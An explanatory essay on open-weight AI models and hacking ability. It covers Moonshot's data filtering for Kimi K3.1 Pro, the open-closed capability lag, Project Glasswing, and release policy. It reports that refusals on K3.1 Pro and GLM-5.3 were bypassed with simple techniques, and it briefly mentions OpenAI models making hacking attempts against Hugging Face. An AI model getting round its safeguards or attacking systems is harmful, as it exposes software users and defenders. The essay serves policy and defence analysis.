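In October 2026, Moonshot AI tried something similar for hacking instead of biology, on a model about 400 times larger. The new model is a version of Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Moonshot found that the model steadily got better at finding and exploiting software flaws as this training increased, as summarized in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). Moonshot attributed the improvement to security material in a late stage of training on general text and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning.

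Moonshot removed the security material from both stages before the open release and kept the general programming tasks. It then tested the resulting model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives the scores for two other open models.

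| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But its score was still 47.7 percentage points higher than Kimi K3's. Without the cuts it would have been 57.2 points higher, so Moonshot prevented only about a sixth of the increase.

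Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne. The company says the released model is still behind closed models that had been available for at least three months. It also argues that open models help organizations find flaws in their own software, especially old programs that few people review.

The effect on attackers was probably smaller than the 9.5-point cut, because they can choose any open model. The best downloadable model in the table, DeepSeek's, solved 85.7% of the tasks. Moonshot's uncut version would have solved 90.5%, so the decision not to release it lowered the best score available to attackers by about five points.

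All four scores are Moonshot's own, and outside tests have covered other things. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test of whether the previous model could turn a known flaw into a complete exploit. FAR.AI's *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* reports that K3.1 Pro's refusals are easy to get around, so an attacker can probably use most of the hacking ability that remains. Outside researchers would need both versions of the model to measure the effect of the cuts, and Moonshot released only the reduced one.

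### Why facts are easier to remove than skills

Filtering left the biology models at chance on the harder test, while Moonshot's model kept most of its hacking ability. The two experiments differ in many ways, including when the developers filtered. Moonshot started from Kimi K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks, so filtering limited further learning without removing the ability it already had.

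The kind of knowledge probably matters too. The details of how a particular virus spreads appear in relatively few documents, and a model that isn't trained on those documents can't easily infer the details from other text. But exploiting software draws on everyday programming skills, such as tracing data through a program and noticing where the code fails to check it. If a developer removed all the text that teaches those skills, the model couldn't program.

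K3.1 Pro's scores support this explanation. The released model scored 47.7 points higher than Kimi K3, although Moonshot had removed the security data from the added training. Some of that data may have remained, but most of the improvement presumably came from training on general programming.

Commercial incentives also discourage stronger filters. Bengio and colleagues use programming as their example of the conflict between safety and usefulness, since customers pay for the same skills that attackers want. Cutting deeply into programming would remove a main reason to use the model, whereas removing some virology would lose the developer a few specialized users.

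Filtering also works badly for some simple behaviors. In two studies, researchers removed toxic and other harmful text from the training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from one of these studies and found no consistent improvement in resistance to fine-tuning. They suspect that a model needs precise information to explain a laboratory method, but not to be rude or to try to comply with a harmful request. If so, filtering can remove some of the information a model would need to help with a weapon, but it can't keep the model from trying to help.

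### Does filtering get weaker as models improve?

There are good reasons to expect data filtering to protect less well as models become more capable. A more capable model might infer some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology that remains in its training data. An attacker might also need fewer documents to teach it the rest. Howe and colleagues found that larger models need fewer examples to learn to resist attacks, and the same ability could help them learn what a developer filtered out.

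Larger models usually train on more text, too, and no filter is perfect. If a filter catches 99% of dangerous documents and the data contains 10,000 of them, 100 get through. With ten times as much text of the same kind, 1,000 get through, and the developer would need a filter that catches 99.9% to keep the number at 100. A more capable model may also learn more from each document that remains.

Developers also gain something from more capable models. A better language model can recognize dangerous documents more accurately, so a developer could catch more of them while discarding fewer harmless medical texts. O'Brien and colleagues removed a lot of harmless text partly because their filter was crude, and they expect better classifiers to reduce this loss.

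There is too little evidence across model sizes to show which effect is larger. Filtering resisted fine-tuning both in Lee and colleagues' models, which have up to 500 million parameters, and in O'Brien and colleagues' models, which are at least 14 times larger. But the two groups used different methods and attacks of very different lengths, so their results can't show a trend. O'Brien and colleagues list the effect of scale as future work.

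The *Deep Ignorance* models were also weak for their size. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer about half of the standard WMDP biology questions, whereas the 8-billion-parameter Llama model in Dombrowski and colleagues' study answered 73%. None of the *Deep Ignorance* models had the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. A model that can plan experiments and read hundreds of papers might recover far more of what a filter removed, and nobody has shown that filtering would protect such a model through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning.

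### What an open-weight developer can keep

Developers of open-weight models can't count on keeping the extra robustness that capable models gain from refusal training. But by filtering training data, they may be able to improve a model's general abilities while limiting its knowledge of a few dangerous subjects. The expected harm per successful attack would then grow more slowly than the model's usefulness.

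How much this helps depends on the attacker's cheapest alternative. The cost of getting dangerous help is roughly

the smallest of: the cost of retraining the model, the cost of supplying the missing information in the prompt, and the cost of using another model

Suppose that retraining a filtered virology model costs $50,000 and collecting the right papers to put in its prompt costs $20,000. The filter has then raised an attacker's lowest cost from a few dollars, the price of removing an unfiltered model's refusals, to $20,000. If another company publishes an equally capable model without a filter, the cost falls back to a few dollars, so the first developer's filter delays attackers only until the second model comes out. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues recommend shared filters for weapons-related text, which could make such delays longer if most developers used them.

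Closed developers can gain more from the same method. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter its model's training data and keep the removed knowledge in a database open only to trusted customers. The vaccine lab would lose little, while a stranger would get a model that never learned the material. An open-weight developer could give trusted labs the same database, but it couldn't stop anyone else from combining the public weights with information they had found themselves.

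## How long does the closed developers' lead last?

A safeguard on the best closed model keeps a capability from attackers only until they can get it from a model without that safeguard. Suppose a closed model can break into company networks, and its classifiers stop every attacker. If someone publishes an open-weight model with the same skill five months later, attackers have waited five months, and better classifiers wouldn't have delayed them any longer. The open-closed lag is the time an open-weight model takes to match the best closed model on a given set of tests. It therefore limits how much closed developers can gain by protecting their models. The lag also affects how well attacks on closed models work, since attackers who need open weights have to write their jailbreaks with older models.

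### The lag on hacking tasks

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) gives the most detailed public measurement of the lead. It compares two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

The first test was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it. The easiest 18 need a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight usually need an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. At every difficulty level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

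The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old closed model that was never among the best at hacking. AISI's overall estimate of four to seven months therefore describes GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two. In AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

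The open models were also cheaper at advertised prices. A full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker with $1,000 could afford 11 runs with Opus, 21 with GLM-5.2 or 840 with V4-Pro, though more runs help little if the model always gets stuck at the same step. On short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

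AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them, as a serious attacker would. The simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones, since it had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The study covers only hacking, so the lag in biology could be quite different.

The comparison is also limited because the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out before April 2026. That month, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Open models might take more than four months to match a jump like that, even if they had stayed four months behind when progress was steadier.

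### What newer measurements add

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got similar results for the same model. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's hacking skills level with Opus 4.6, but its overall abilities level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

In CAISI's joint evaluation with AISI later in July, Kimi K3 completed the whole 32-step attack in one of ten runs, while the most reliable closed model completed it in seven of ten. NIST also reports a test with 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome. The best closed models used about 20 of the flaws to run code of their choice, the most serious result. Kimi K3 never did this, although it scored higher overall than GLM-5.2.

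The next open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, came much closer. After its weights were released in August, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic found in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that it could build complete exploits without human help. Anthropic considers its own Mythos Preview the first model to have done this with sophisticated exploits, less than five months earlier. GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading closed models on multi-stage attacks. The security company Irregular found that it could complete three of 13 at least once, the company's best result for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests* (2026). In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry combined several tests into one index for the research group Epoch AI and found a lag of six to seven months. By that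 estimate, open models in August would match closed models from January or February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview.

Measured by a single test, the lag can be zero. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat Fable 5. Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find flaws, so the score is a poor guide to its other hacking skills.

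*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures general ability with an index designed for comparing models over long periods. On that index, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on December 1.

| Measurement | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
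| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Barry, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, general index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months |
| Raschka, general index | Amazon Ergo | 6 months |

These lags are mostly measured on the day an open model is released, and attackers usually wait longer. By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, so its lag had grown from 64 days to 93. If each new open leader arrives L days behind and the next one takes m days to appear, the lag rises from L to L + m and averages L + m/2. With L at 64 and m at 60, the average is 94 days. Raschka also counts only closed models that the public could use. A developer may have had the same ability for months before release, and trusted defenders could have been using it.

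### Is the gap closing?

Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, fitted a line to open models' shrinking lag behind closed models on one popular index and projected that the lag would reach zero on that date. Dborin didn't believe the forecast. Averaged over 18 benchmarks, the lag had stayed just under five months for the whole period. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a related index from the same company.

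The choice of test can distort the trend as well as the lag. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one fixed set of benchmarks for all models, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. Leaders and followers look alike on an old test that every good model nearly aces. Raschka's figures, which avoid some of this problem, show no steady decline. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. The drop in AISI's estimate from 6–10 months to 4–7 is better evidence that the gap in hacking has narrowed, but the newer estimate for GLM-5.3 is back at 6–7 months.

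A constant lag in months can also hide a growing gap in ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months in the length of tasks that models can complete, and finds that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. The best closed model can then complete tasks longer than the best open model's by a factor of

2^(lag / doubling time) = 2^(4.4 / 5.5) = 1.74

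If the doubling time falls to 3.6 months, METR's latest estimate, the same lag gives a factor of 2.3. Defenders would have to prepare for a bigger change in the same amount of time.

### Using the delay

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner defines the adaptation buffer as the time between when a dangerous capability is clearly coming and when it is widely available. Toner expects only a delay in its spread, because a given capability keeps getting cheaper to reproduce. One that required a world-class computing cluster may need only a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. Preventing its spread forever would require policing smaller and smaller computers.

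Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability, as can researchers by forecasting the capability earlier. Defenders can use the time in ways that needn't involve AI, such as training power company staff or stockpiling protective equipment for a pandemic. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) also argue for adaptation, because limiting the spread of a capability gets harder as more developers can build it.

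For software flaws, the buffer is long enough only if

time to find + time to verify + time to fix + time to install < buffer

A capable model mostly shortens the first of these. Project Glasswing has tested how much that helps. Anthropic began it on April 7, 2026, by giving about 50 organizations access to Mythos Preview while keeping the model from the public. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the developer Willison (2026) supported the restriction because the software industry needed time to prepare.

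The partners found flaws quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 22 they had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

Fixing was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 such projects, and the model rated 6,202 possible flaws as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of them. About 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had rated them. By May 22, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

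In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) checked Anthropic's public records on behalf of the security company VulnCheck, about five months into the project. Anthropic reported 26,153 findings, but its ledger listed only 202 as fixed. Its dashboard listed 421, which is still only 1.6% of the findings. The backlog is less alarming than its size suggests, because maintainers rated 51% of the flaws as high or critical, compared with Claude's 92%, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings.

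The ledger listed another 2,096 flaws that maintainers knew about but had not confirmed as fixed. At 421 fixes in five months, clearing them would take about two more years. The pace should improve, since the early months included setting up the project and many reports were recent. But it would have to be several times faster to clear them within a lag of four to seven months.

A published fix doesn't end the danger either, because attackers can use it to find the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. For about $1,000 in computing, the model produced working attacks against six recent versions of the browser. So even Mozilla, which made excellent use of its early access, left users exposed between publishing fixes and delivering them. Delivering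 fixes faster would reduce this risk more than finding flaws faster.

### What could lengthen or shorten the lag

Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so chip controls may slow their developers. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, argued that China lacks the most advanced chips and the data for a leading model. Toner thinks export controls can realistically limit who builds the largest computing clusters, but are useless for stopping someone with eight processors in a basement. The controls can therefore delay the first open model with a given ability, but they do little to stop people from running it once its weights are public.

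Developers can also reduce their need for chips by further training a model they already have. According to its model card, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and owes all its gains to later training. Its scores on exploitation tests more than doubled in about two months. Z.ai wrote that hacking ability had developed faster than it expected, which suggests that an open-weight developer could shorten the lag without meaning to.

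Distillation, or training on a closed model's answers, is another shortcut. According to thenote.app's *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, a summary of an Axios story, researchers suspect that Z.ai built GLM-5.2 partly by distilling GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, though nobody has shown that it did. If distillation is common, safeguards on closed models may lengthen their developers' lead, because other models can't be trained on answers that the closed models refuse to give. This might explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at exploits than in general. It would also give closed developers a reason to filter hacking requests beyond stopping the people who make them.

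Theft of a closed model's weights could end the lag at once. A government that stole the weights might keep them secret, and then only one attacker would gain. If the thief published them, the adaptation buffer would end for everyone.

Open-weight developers can hold back releases, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that Z.ai delayed the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, then published them under a license that allows almost any use. Two weeks is short compared with a lag of several months, and the safeguards Z.ai added were weak. Fasano and colleagues got past them 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Moonshot made a more substantial attempt by removing hacking data from K3.1 Pro, but most of the new ability remained.

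Restraint by one company also does little if another goes ahead. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers that release capable models with open weights. If each of seven developers independently had an 80% chance of withholding a dangerous model, the chance that all of them would do so is 0.8^7, or about 21%. With two developers, it would be 64%. An agreement could work much better than independent choices, but every developer would have to keep to it.

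### The case for releasing the weights

Early access to a closed model directly helps only the defenders who get it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports adding about 150 organizations to the original 50 and estimates that hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals will probably need the most advanced tools. The partners are therefore a fraction of one percent of that group. Anthropic chose them well, since a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people, and one fix in widely used software protects everyone who installs it. But those fixes don't protect software that an organization wrote for itself, such as a hospital's own booking system.

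Z.ai made this argument when it launched GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen reported that it wanted open-source developers and small security teams to have advanced tools too, not just a few closed companies. Price matters for such teams because scanning a large program might take thousands of model runs, and a volunteer can afford far more of them at $0.28 than at $12.50.

Open models also make users less dependent on providers. People can run them on private machines, adapt them to their own systems and study how they work, as AISI does in some of its own safety research. A provider can't change these models or take them away, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 during the suspension in June 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used open-weight models to help fend off hacking attempts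 by OpenAI models.

Some trained robustness also survives in open weights, because people who run a model have no reason to remove defenses that protect them from outsiders. A company that uses an open model to read its email, for example, wants the model to resist prompt injection. CAISI tried 31 public attacks of this kind on GLM-5.2, and none worked. GLM-5.2 also held out longer against automated attack search than other open models, though not as long as the closed US models. So open-weight developers and their users can benefit from better robustness training when the attacker is an outsider.

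Restricting the best models also leaves attackers with other options. Axios noted that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without Mythos, and that the security firm Aisle claimed to outperform Mythos on several tests. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that controls on nuclear weapons were costly even though enriched uranium provided a physical bottleneck. Copying a file has no such bottleneck, so controls on models would have to be much more intrusive to be equally effective.

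The strongest reason for caution is that nobody can undo an open-weight release. The developer of a closed model can start with tight limits and relax them, as Anthropic did when it followed Mythos Preview with Fable, and can tighten them again after a mistake. An open-weight developer who discovers a dangerous ability a month after release can only warn people. Open weights also let attackers hide by running the model privately. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe worries less about Mythos than about criminal groups running teams of hacking agents on their own hardware.

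This makes a delay valuable when a developer is unsure how dangerous a model is. Let p be the chance that testing during the delay reveals a serious danger, H the harm that the developer would then avoid by not releasing the model, b the benefit that defenders lose for each month without it, and m the number of months. Waiting is worthwhile if

p × H > m × b

For example, if a delay has a 5% chance of avoiding $1 billion of harm, the left side is $50 million, and a five-month delay is justified as long as defenders lose less than $10 million a month. But H includes only the harm that this release would add. If a similar open model is already available, H is close to zero and waiting mostly hurts defenders. The first open model to reach a new level of hacking ability therefore deserves much more caution than the second.
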